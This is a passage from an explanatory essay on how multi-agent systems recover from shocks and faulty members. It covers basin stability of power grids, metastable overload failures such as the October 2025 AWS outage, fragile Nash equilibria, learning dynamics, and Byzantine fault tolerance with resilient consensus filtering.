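In a power grid, for example, all the generators have to turn in step. If a short circuit briefly cuts one off, its turbine still receives power that the generator cannot pass on, so the generator speeds up. When the line reconnects, the generator either falls back into step or keeps running at the wrong speed, which is an alternative stable state. If it stays out of step, operators have to disconnect it, which can push other generators out of step. In a simple model, the synchronised state is stable against small disturbances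 as long as the line can carry more power than the generator produces, but its basin is small when there is little capacity to spare.

In simulations of 1,000 artificial power grids, with 500 random shocks to each of their 100 nodes, the grids recovered least often from shocks to nodes beside a dead end, a part of the grid connected to the rest by a single line. In a model of the Northern European grid, adding 27 lines (about 8% more) to connect the dead ends left no nodes with poor basin stability. The model treated all lines as equally strong and all generators as alike, so the results reflect only the grid's layout.

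A network that is more stable by linear analysis can also have lower basin stability. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 oscillators, which are units that repeat a cycle, and varied the wiring from regular to random. More random wiring made synchrony easier to achieve by the standard linear measure, but basin stability fell exponentially. The power grids of Britain, the western United States and much of Europe lie between regular and random, which Menck and colleagues conjecture is a compromise between the two kinds of stability. Cost is a simpler explanation, since short lines to nearby places are cheaper and also make a network more regular.

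### Which shocks to count

The weakness of the measure is that its answer depends on the shocks sampled. In the toy system, with shocks drawn evenly from a range that starts at zero, the results are:

| Largest shock in the sample | Basin stability if b = 5 | Basin stability if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |

A comparison between two systems is only meaningful if both face the same shocks. The first system does better in every row, but comparing its score from the last row with the other system's score from the first would reverse the ranking.

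Researchers usually set the range of simulated shocks by hand. *On structural and dynamical factors determining the integrated basin instability* (2019), a study of power grids, draws each node's phase from the full circle and its frequency from −100 to 100, with every combination equally likely. Real short circuits are not distributed this evenly. Menck and colleagues acknowledge that basin stability "contains no information on the external perturbations" and suggest weighting shocks by how likely they are. They also repeated their network simulations with a smaller range and found no qualitative difference, so rankings can be less sensitive to the range than the percentages are.

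Sampling can also miss rare shocks from which the system doesn't return. If a system returns from all 500 sampled shocks, the true failure rate could still be about one in 170. The count also doesn't measure what happens on the way back. The two robots in the previous section always return to their positions, so their basin stability is 100% even though one of them hits the shelving. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) therefore adds a second measure, survivability, which is the probability that the system stays within a desirable region after a shock.

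Sampling also requires a model that can simulate every shock. Van Kan, Jegminat and Donges (2021), in *Estimating nonlinear stability from time series data*, try to estimate stability without such a model by using records of a system that has suffered strong disturbances, and they test the method on two simple climate models. The records have to be long enough to contain several large shocks, which operators try to avoid. For large power grids a model exists, but the simulations take too much computation, so Zhu, Nauck and colleagues (2026), in *Network Measure-Enriched GNNs*, develop neural networks to predict grid stability.

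### A change that helps one measure and hurts the other

A change that speeds up a system's return can also shrink its basin. Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2023) found such a case in *Deeper but smaller*. They simulated 83 identical oscillators in a ring, where each one adjusts its timing to nearby oscillators. They then added group interactions, in which an oscillator responds to the combined state of two others.

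Stronger group interactions made the synchronised state and other orderly patterns more stable against small disturbances. The share of these patterns that were stable rose from under 30% to over 80%, so a test with small disturbances would have shown steady improvement. But when Zhang and colleagues started the ring from 100,000 random states, fewer runs reached any orderly pattern as the interactions grew stronger. Most ended in partly or wholly disordered states.

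This trade-off does not always occur. Wang, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure*, studied the same ring and found that moderate group interactions leave the basins almost unchanged. Under constant random noise, the ring also took longer to leave a pattern as these interactions became stronger. The harm begins only beyond a certain strength, which is higher when the pairwise interactions are also strong.

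### Overload that feeds itself

Computer services can also get stuck in a bad state that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues called this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Suppose that a group of servers can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. The programs that send the requests, called clients, wait one second for an answer and try each request up to three times. A failure can then unfold as follows:

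1. A background task takes up most of the servers' processing power for a minute, and their capacity drops to 200 requests a second.
2. A queue builds up, and new requests soon wait longer than a second.
3. The clients stop waiting and send their requests again, and then a third time. Demand rises to 1,800 a second.
4. The background task ends and capacity returns to 1,000. Demand is still 800 above it, so the queue keeps growing.
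5. The servers work through the queue in order, so they spend their time on requests that the clients have already abandoned. New requests time out as well, and each of them arrives three times.

The servers are now working at full capacity but answering almost no live requests. The failure depends on the wasted work in the last step. If the servers skipped abandoned requests, they could handle 1,000 live ones a second, more than enough for the 600 they need to answer.

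At a normal load of 300 requests a second, the same slowdown raises demand to at most 900. When capacity returns, the servers can handle 100 more requests a second than arrive, so the queue shrinks. A one-minute slowdown leaves at most 42,000 requests in the queue, which take up to seven minutes to clear. The retries then stop, and demand falls back to 300.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this result. A service is safe from metastable failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load. In the example, the limit is 1,000/3, or 333 requests a second. Above the limit, a service can still recover from a brief trigger if the multiplied load is below capacity when the trigger ends. At a normal load of 600 requests a second, clients can be averaging up to 1.67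 attempts per request at that point, compared with 1.11 at a load of 900.

Recovery shows hysteresis. The service ran well at 600 before the slowdown, but now even a cut to 400 would leave demand at 1,200. Operators can turn away nearly half the customers to bring the load below 333, then wait for the queue to clear before letting everyone back in. They could also add servers until capacity exceeds 1,800, or switch off retries. Allowing one retry instead of two would not be enough, because demand would still be 1,200.

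Always staying below the limit would avoid the problem, but it would leave two-thirds of the servers' capacity idle. Huang and colleagues give another example of why operators are tempted to exceed such a limit. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the cache stays empty.

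Retries and caches are each sensible on their own, but their interaction with an overloaded server causes problems. Teams of language models may have a similar problem when members keep confirming a false conclusion to one another.

### How often it happens and how operators end it

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. A case from inside Twitter brought the total to 22, across 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the previous decade were metastable.

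About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load. Retries kept the failure going in more than half the cases. Outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted over three days. Operators shed load in over 55% of cases, for instance by dropping or limiting requests. Other operators restarted servers to clear the queues, added capacity or changed a setting.

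These numbers do not measure how common metastable failures are among all failures, because organisations mostly publish reports on serious incidents. Many of the reports are also vague, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as only plausible. The cases do show that metastable failures occur at companies with ample money and expertise.

The Twitter case shows that shedding load may not be enough. In Huang and colleagues' account, a load test on a busy day lengthened the queue of a core service. The waiting requests took up memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that programs no longer need. This slowed the service and lengthened the queue further, so the feedback reduced capacity instead of multiplying requests. Operators cut the load in steps, but the share of successful requests was still falling when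 the load was more than 20% below its pre-peak level. The share stopped falling only after they had shed enough load, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service.

Engineers and researchers disagree about how new the idea of metastable failure is. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025) still call metastable failures "a relatively new phenomenon" in *Modeling Metastability*. Brooker has a point that the mechanism was already known, but the survey was needed to show how much it matters in large computer services.

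### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in an AWS region in Northern Virginia started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. The outage took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the outage in detail and gives all times in Pacific time.

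The first fault was in the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three independent copies of a program kept these addresses up to date, so that the failure of one would not matter. One copy fell far behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. This left the database with no address at 11:48 PM, and none of the copies could repair the damage. Engineers manually restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

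Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts virtual servers, and renews it by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed the DynamoDB database, so leases lapsed throughout the night. When the database came back, the manager tried to renew them across the whole region. There were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure put more work in the queue. The manager stopped making progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

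AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 AM, but other parts took much longer:

| Part | Back to normal | Time after the addresses were restored | Why it took so long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 2:40 AM | 15 minutes | Customers' computers had stored the faulty address record, which had to expire |
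| Leases on physical machines | 5:28 AM | 3 hours | Renewals timed out and joined the queue again |
| Load balancers, which spread traffic over servers | 9:36 AM | 7 hours | Health checks failed on healthy machines, and automatic responses took capacity away |
| Network settings for new servers | 10:36 AM | 8 hours | A backlog had built up while no new servers could start |
| Starting new servers without limits | 1:50 PM | 11 hours | Engineers lifted the limits on requests gradually |
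| Last clusters of Redshift, a data-analysis service | 4:05 AM the next day | 26 hours | Replacement machines could not start, so repairs piled up |

The recovery itself caused the load balancer problems. New servers went into service before their network settings had arrived, so their health checks failed and then passed again, and the system kept removing the servers and putting them back. This added to the load on the health-checking system, and the resulting delays triggered automatic switching that removed still more capacity. Engineers ended the connection errors by turning off the automatic switching.

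The problems with the leases and the load balancers fit the pattern of a metastable failure, because each was stuck in a loop that engineers had to break. The problem with the network settings was an ordinary backlog. Redshift's automatic repairs needed to start new machines, and they left clusters unusable while that was impossible. Amazon announced that all services had returned to normal by 3:01 PM on 20 October, although AWS later reported that the last Redshift clusters were still unavailable that night. AWS has not published how much work the lease manager could handle or how much it received, so outsiders cannot calculate how close it was to its limit before the failure.

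AWS plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to limit incoming work based on queue length. It is also adding tests of the lease manager's recovery to its existing scale tests. Like basin stability, these tests cover only the shocks somebody thought to include. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) note that a service has too many possible settings and behaviours for engineers to test them all. They propose narrowing the search with mathematical queue models, then simulations and emulations of the service, to predict when it is vulnerable.

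## Why does a Nash equilibrium not protect a group from disruption?

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In a disruption, several players may change strategy at once, or a player may break down and act against its own interest, and the group then has to recover.

A failed state can also be a Nash equilibrium. In the overloaded service from the last section, a single client that stops resending its requests barely shortens the queue and gives up its small chance of an answer. No client gains by stopping alone, so the overload continues.

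### Leaving in pairs and leaving alone

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each earns 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two earn 2 and the rest earn nothing. In every other case, nobody earns anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. But any two players who switch together double their earnings and leave everyone else with nothing.

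In the other game, a group sits at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each earns 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave earn 1 and those who stay earn 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, and no other outcome gives anyone more. Yet if a single player leaves, for whatever reason, all the others earn 0.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a stronger kind of equilibrium in 2006 that covers both cases:

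- A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can gain by changing together. (This use of "resilient" has nothing to do with recovery.)
- It is *t-immune* if no other player ends up worse off when up to t players do anything at all.
- It is *(k,t)-robust* if it has both properties. The formal definition in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) asks for slightly more: the coalition must have nothing to gain even while the t faulty players misbehave.

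A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, which means that no player can gain by deviating alone, provided that no one malfunctions. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also defines a stricter version of robustness, in which a coalition cannot deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members. In Halpern's first game, the equilibrium is not 2-resilient because two players can both gain by deviating together. In the bargaining game, staying at the table is k-resilient for every k, since no coalition can gain by leaving, but it is not even 1-immune, since one player who leaves for any reason harms those who stay.

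The table has a much sturdier equilibrium, in which everyone leaves. A player who leaves earns 1 whatever the others do, and no coalition smaller than the whole group gains by coming back. But this equilibrium pays half as much. Which is better depends on how often players fail. If each of the other players leaves with probability p, independently, staying earns on average

2(1 − p)^(n−1)

where n is the number of players. With four players, staying beats leaving as long as p is below 21%. With a hundred players, p has to be below 0.7%.

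Halpern notes that, unlike a Nash equilibrium, a (k,t)-robust equilibrium does not always exist. It can exist in more games if the players have a mediator, a trusted third party that collects information and advises each player. If there are more than 3k + 3t players, they can replace the mediator by talking among themselves. With one player seeking an advantage and one malfunctioning, that takes at least seven players, so four warehouse robots are too few. If the players can use public-key cryptography, more than k + t players are enough for an approximate version.

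### The price of malice

Immunity is all or nothing, but it is often more useful to know how much damage a few bad players do. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, measure this damage with what they call the price of malice. Their example is a grid of n computers. Each owner either pays 1 for antivirus software or risks a loss of L. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between unprotected neighbours. An unprotected computer in a connected patch of k computers therefore expects to lose

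L × k/n

and its owner has no reason to buy the software as long as the patch contains at most n/L computers.

Now suppose that b of the owners are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave arbitrarily. Here they claim to have the software but do not, and the other owners do not suspect it. Let PoB(b) be the total cost to the ordinary owners in the worst equilibrium with b liars, divided by the lowest cost that perfect cooperation could achieve. The price of malice is

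PoM(b) = PoB(b)/PoB(0)

The main result is that, with s ordinary owners and fewer than L/2 − 1 liars, the price of malice grows in proportion to

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL)

With more liars than that, it grows in proportion to L.

Suppose that in a grid of 100 by 100 computers with L = 100, every second column has the software. Each unprotected column is a patch of 100 computers, so each computer in it has a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of 1. Protection also costs 1, so nobody gains by switching, and the total cost is 10,000. If there is one liar in each of ten successive protected columns, the liars join eleven unprotected columns into one patch of 1,110 computers, in which each ordinary owner expects to lose 11.1. Ten liars among 10,000 owners thus more than double the total cost, to 21,100. With 49 liars placed this way, it exceeds 250,000.

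The damage grows with the square of the number of liars because each additional liar enlarges the patch and makes the virus more likely to start there.

The result changes if the owners know how many liars there are and prepare for the worst case. With 100 liars on this grid, every ordinary owner would buy the software, and the total cost would be 9,900, about the same as with no liars. Moscibroda and colleagues call this the fear factor and note that the threat of malicious players might leave a selfish group better off. They prove only a limit on how large such a gain could be.

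The liars can also prevent the owners from reaching an equilibrium. Without liars, owners who keep adjusting their choices settle quickly. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that on any network, two liars can keep the others adjusting forever by repeatedly announcing that they have changed their minds, and on some networks one liar is enough.

### Matching pennies

Play can go on forever even when no player lies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, since the opponent can exploit any other strategy.

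Suppose that each player gradually shifts towards whichever side currently earns more. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads, and q the same for player 2. The replicator equation, a standard model of learning and of natural selection, then gives

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

At p = q = 0.5 both rates are zero. Now a shock pushes p to 0.8, and play goes through these stages:

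| Time since the shock | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | Player 2 shifts to tails to avoid matching |
| A quarter of a lap | 50% | 20% | Player 1 shifts to tails to match |
| Half a lap | 20% | 50% | Player 2 shifts to heads |
| Three quarters of a lap | 50% | 80% | Player 1 shifts to heads |

After a full lap, play is back at 80% and 50%. It never gets closer to the equilibrium, because the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays at 0.04 along the path, and at the equilibrium it is 0.0625. The return rate, as defined earlier for the robots, is therefore zero. During the lap, when both players show heads 72% of the time, player 1 wins 0.2 a round on average, and a quarter of a lap later player 1 loses 0.2 a round.

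The replicator equation is one of a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty term keeps the player from committing to one action too early. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and where the equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost every path under these rules repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. This also holds when the players use different penalty terms, and in networks of such games. The proof is for learning in continuous time.

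### What learning rules cannot guarantee

Some rules, such as optimistic mirror descent, do converge in games of this kind. But *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is uncoupled, meaning that a player can see what the others do but does not know their payoffs.

One of their proofs uses a game with three players, who each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. They cannot all succeed, and the only Nash equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal odds. The argument goes as follows:

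1. Raise one of player 3's payoffs from 1 to 1.04. In the new equilibrium, player 1 chooses its first option 51% of the time, and the others stay at 50%.
2. A rule that converges to this equilibrium must stand still there, so player 1 stays at 51%.
3. Player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs and cannot tell the new game from the old. It must therefore also stand still at 51% in the old game, where it ought to return to 50%.
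4. The same is true of the other two players, so no player corrects its own errors.
5. The decay rates of a system's modes add up to the rates at which the agents correct their own errors. For the two robots in the second section, these were 1 and 2. Here the sum is zero, so the modes cannot all decay, and the equilibrium is not asymptotically stable.

The theorem applies to smooth rules with a positive return rate at the equilibrium, and it assumes that players do not know each other's payoffs. Robots from one manufacturer can know each other's payoffs, and robots that share a single payoff know them automatically. Hart and Mas-Colell list several families of games in which uncoupled rules do reach a Nash equilibrium, often because a player can infer something about the others' payoffs from its own. So the theorem matters most when the agents belong to different owners. A team with a shared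 payoff may instead converge to a bad equilibrium, such as the two parked robots in the first section.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of ignorance. It allows any rule that determines the players' next strategies from their current ones without sudden jumps, as long as the rule leaves those strategies unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. For one game with two players and three options each, no such rule converges to the equilibria from every starting point.

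The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no hole in it. Convergence here strictly means that some quantity falls steadily until play reaches an equilibrium, and that this quantity has the same value all along the loop. A convergent rule would have to shrink the whole space onto the loop, which is impossible for much the same reason that a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing.

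This result is narrow because games with such a continuous loop of equilibria are rare. In almost all games, a trivial rule converges by computing one equilibrium and moving straight toward it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the theorem to a less exceptional set of games and to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone, up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This extension requires the stronger assumption that all approximate equilibria, and nothing else, are resting places.

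The trivial rule requires computing a Nash equilibrium, which is believed to be infeasible in large games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that this is the real obstacle. They conjecture that no rule with easily computable steps converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, unless a class of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy. Under a similar assumption, they prove this for rules whose progress is also easy to measure, but the general conjecture remains open.

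None of this rules out learning at random. Milionis and colleagues point out that players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the game. That is too slow for a group that has to recover from a shock.

### Building small mistakes into the equilibrium

Game theorists have long known that a Nash equilibrium can be fragile, and have refined the concept. One refinement, trembling-hand perfection, keeps only equilibria in which each player's strategy is still a best reply when the others make mistakes with some tiny probability. It rules out the two parked robots, because if one robot might drive to the rack by mistake, the other does better by driving there than by staying parked. But it accepts staying at Halpern's bargaining table, because with four players staying is the best reply as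 long as each of the others leaves by mistake less than about 21% of the time. Trembling-hand perfection requires that players would still choose the equilibrium, but it doesn't limit the harm to them when a mistake occurs. Halpern lists it among the refinements that do not solve the problem of faulty players.

Stochastic stability goes further by letting the mistakes continue indefinitely. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced a notion of long-run stability under random shocks and showed that it differs from being an attractor of the system without shocks. In current usage, a state is stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends there does not shrink to zero as mistakes become arbitrarily rare (see, for example, *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, 2026).

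At the bargaining table, this test gives a different answer. Suppose that four players reconsider one at a time, in random order. Each picks the best reply to what the others are doing, but 1% of the time does the opposite. From a state in which everyone stays, one player who leaves by mistake is usually enough to make the others leave too. To return, three players have to sit down by mistake, one after another, before the others get up again. Solving this model gives:

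| | Everyone at the table | Everyone gone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the long run | 0.01% | 96% |
| Average number of decisions before the group reaches the other state | 140 | 1.4 million |

As mistakes become rarer, the share of time the group spends away from the table approaches 100%, so only the state in which everyone has left is stochastically stable. Testing for stochastic stability therefore reveals the fragility that testing for trembling-hand perfection does not.

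But the label does not include the waiting times. If the players make one decision a minute, the table empties in a little over two hours and fills again after two and a half years. If mistakes are ten times rarer, the return takes about a thousand times as long. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's 1993 observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a group from one stable state to another. In *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...* (2000), Ellison developed ways to estimate how fast such changes happen, and found that they are faster when they can proceed through intermediate stable states. The bargaining table has no such states between empty and full on the way back.

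The model also assumes that mistakes are small and independent. If the four players decided simultaneously, the chance that all four would leave by mistake would be one in 100 million. But four robots running the same faulty program can all stop at once far more often than that.

Designers can also choose a learning rule whose stochastically stable states are good ones. In the long run, the rule in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) settles on states that maximize the lowest payoff any player gets, with payoffs measured on a transformed scale. But a good long-run state may depend on every player's cooperation. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) considers similar learners when one player is stuck on a fixed action. The others then learn as if they were playing the smaller game that remains. In one example, the two remaining players could get 0.9 between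 them, but the only Nash equilibrium of their smaller game gives them 0.2.

### Learning without regret

Learners can more reliably reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium. In it, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled learning rules can converge to correlated equilibria. They suggest, half in jest, that coordination obeys a conservation law, so the learning rule has to supply coordination if the type of equilibrium does not include it.

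Many of these results rest on regret, the difference per round between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under the rules described above, a player's regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the other players do. Unlike the guarantee of a Nash equilibrium, this one holds even when opponents are broken or hostile. If every player's regret shrinks to zero, their average behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

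However, average play can differ greatly from actual play. In matching pennies, both players show heads exactly half the time over a full cycle, so their average play matches the Nash equilibrium even though their actual play never comes near it. The set of coarse correlated equilibria is also large, and some of them consist entirely of actions that are worse than an alternative no matter what the other players do.

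A player without regret can also take a long time to recover from a shock. Suppose a robot at the bargaining table learns by adding up what each action would have earned. For 1,000 rounds everyone stays, so staying earns 2 a round and leaving would have earned 1. Then another robot breaks down and leaves for good. Staying now earns 0 and leaving would earn 1, but in the robot's totals staying is still ahead by 1,000, and this lead shrinks by only 1 a round. The robot therefore stays for about another 1,000 rounds and earns nothing. By then it has earned about 2,000, the same as if it had left from the start, so its regret is close to zero. The recovery takes longer if there were more rounds before the shock. A robot that gave less weight to old rounds would react sooner, but the guarantee above assumes that every round counts equally.

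### Definitions that include recovery

One response is to describe where play ends up instead of looking for equilibria. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes doing this for any game and learning rule, using the chain recurrent set. This set contains every state to which play can return if it gets arbitrarily small nudges along the way. In matching pennies under the replicator equation, that is every state, because small nudges can move play from one loop to the next in either direction. The description is correct, but it doesn't predict which loop the players will be on after a shock.

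Recent work has instead looked for equilibria that withstand particular errors. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) keeps the payoffs fixed and examines errors in the reported state of the population. Suppose many robots choose between two aisles and each prefers the emptier one. An even split is stable because robots drift away from the more crowded aisle. But it is not state-robust, because a slightly wrong report of the numbers gives every robot a reason to choose the same aisle.

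*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) studies errors in the payoffs. In games where players choose from a continuous range, an arbitrarily small change to one player's payoff function can destroy any equilibrium if the change is measured only by its size. The paper therefore also measures how much the change alters the slope of the payoffs. Equilibria can survive changes that are small in both respects if they lie at a corner of the range, where every possible move makes a player clearly worse off. Some common types of game, including certain models of traffic routing, almost always have such an equilibrium.

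*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) comes closest to including recovery in the definition. It models a network as a game over time between a defender and an attacker, and calls the network resilient if the defender has a policy that limits the loss and restores performance even against the worst attacker strategy. Unlike a Nash equilibrium alone, this definition covers both damage and recovery. But the paper measures performance by total discounted loss, counting later losses for less. Unless the discount is steep, a network that loses all its traffic for one hour scores about the same as one that loses a tenth of its traffic for ten hours, though the first may be far worse for a hospital that depends on the network.

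## How many faulty agents can a distributed system absorb?

A distributed system can absorb faults in fewer than a third of its agents if the faulty ones may do anything and the rest still have to agree. Distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, usually states robustness as the number f of a protocol's n agents that can be faulty while the protocol still guarantees a correct result. If faulty agents can only stop working, 2f + 1 agents are enough. If they are Byzantine, meaning they may lie or tell different agents different things, the group needs 3f + 1.

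### Why three agents cannot cope with one liar

The larger number comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around a city, some of them traitors. The same problem arises when a lead warehouse robot orders the others to "go" or "wait" at a crossing. A robot is honest if it follows the protocol. All honest followers must act on the same order, and if the leader is honest, that must be the order it sent.

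With a leader and two followers, a single faulty robot makes this impossible:

1. Suppose the leader is honest and sends "go" to both. Follower 2 is faulty and tells follower 1 that it received "wait". Follower 1 must go, because the honest leader said so.
2. Now suppose the leader is faulty. It sends "go" to follower 1 and "wait" to follower 2, who truthfully passes this on. Follower 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so it must go again.
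3. By the same reasoning, a follower that hears "wait" from the leader must wait. In the second case, the two honest followers therefore act on different orders.

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They refer readers to a rigorous version.

A third follower solves the problem. The followers tell one another what they heard, and each takes the majority. If the leader is honest, every honest follower has at least two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the leader is faulty, all three followers are honest and compare the same three messages, so they reach the same decision. For larger groups, Lamport and colleagues argue by contradiction. If 3f agents could cope with f faulty ones, three robots could each simulate a third of the agents and solve the three-robot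 case, which is impossible.

The proof assumes that a faulty follower can misreport the leader's order. If robots sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the bound no longer applies and the protocol tolerates any number of traitors. Both versions assume that every message arrives and that a robot notices when one is missing, so neither covers a wireless network that goes down. When each group tolerates as many faults as the bound allows, the original protocol for unsigned messages needs 9 messages per order among 4 agents, 156 among 7 and 3,609 among 10. Later protocols need far fewer messages, but the bound still applies to them.

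### Agreement by averaging

Robots that have to agree on a number, such as a common speed, often do so by averaging. In each round, every robot replaces its value with the average of its own value and its neighbours'. Suppose that five robots all hear one another. Four start at 10, and the fifth has a stuck sensor and reports 50 in every round. The four always share the same value x, which changes as follows:

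x(t+1) = (4x(t) + 50)/5

The four robots' distance from 50 shrinks by a fifth each round, so they are at 18 after one round, 45.7 after ten and 49.5 after twenty. The equilibrium is whatever value the broken robot reports. The system still passes the tests of the first two sections, because it has a single equilibrium, every starting point leads to it, and the distance to it never grows.

The filtering rule of LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, prevents this. The designer picks a number F, the most faulty neighbours that any agent should have to cope with. In each round, every honest agent:

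1. sorts the values that it receives from its neighbours;
2. discards the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
3. does the same with the lowest values below its own;
4. averages its own value with whatever is left.

With F = 1, each of the four robots discards the 50 and averages four tens, so it stays at 10.

The rule keeps honest agents within the range of their own starting values on any network, but a faulty agent can still shift their values within that range. If the four robots start at 8, 9, 11 and 12 and the fifth still reports 50, they settle at 10.67, although their starting values average 10. The agents above 8 discard the 8 as well as the 50, which raises the result.

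### The network that the rule needs

Filtering can also stop an entirely honest group from agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent receives values from everyone in its own group and from two agents in the other. If one group starts at 0, the other starts at 10 and F = 2, every agent discards the two outside values as extreme, and no agent ever changes its value. The network looks strong by the older measure, connectivity, because at least five agents must be removed to split it.

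LeBlanc and colleagues therefore introduced a different measure, *r-robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The eight-agent network is not 3-robust, since no agent in either group has more than two neighbours outside its own group. An agent that may discard F outside values needs at least F + 1 outside neighbours to be sure of keeping one of their values.

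A network can tolerate up to F Byzantine agents exactly when its honest agents alone form an (F + 1)-robust network. A designer doesn't know in advance which agents will fail, but a (2F + 1)-robust network meets this condition whichever ones do. Five robots that all hear one another form a 3-robust network, which is enough for F = 1.

In a network where every agent hears every other, the condition reduces to the Byzantine bound. Such a network of m agents is ⌈m/2⌉-robust, the maximum for its size. Removing F faulty agents from n leaves n − F, and ⌈(n − F)/2⌉ is at least F + 1 only if n is at least 3F + 1.

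In sparser networks the condition is hard to check. A group of 20 agents has about 1.7 billion pairs of subgroups to compare. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies the rule to robots, notes that the general version of the check is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all networks is unlikely to exist. Building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. A designer can start from a small r-robust network and add agents one at a time, connecting each so that it receives information from at least r existing agents. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

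### Faults beyond the bound and faults in common

These guarantees end abruptly at the bound. Suppose that two of the five robots are stuck at 50 while the other three still filter with F = 1. Each honest robot discards one 50 and keeps the other, so that

x(t+1) = (3x(t) + 50)/4

The three robots again end up at 50, and they get there faster than the four did without a filter. Setting F = 1 does not guarantee even partial protection against two faulty agents.

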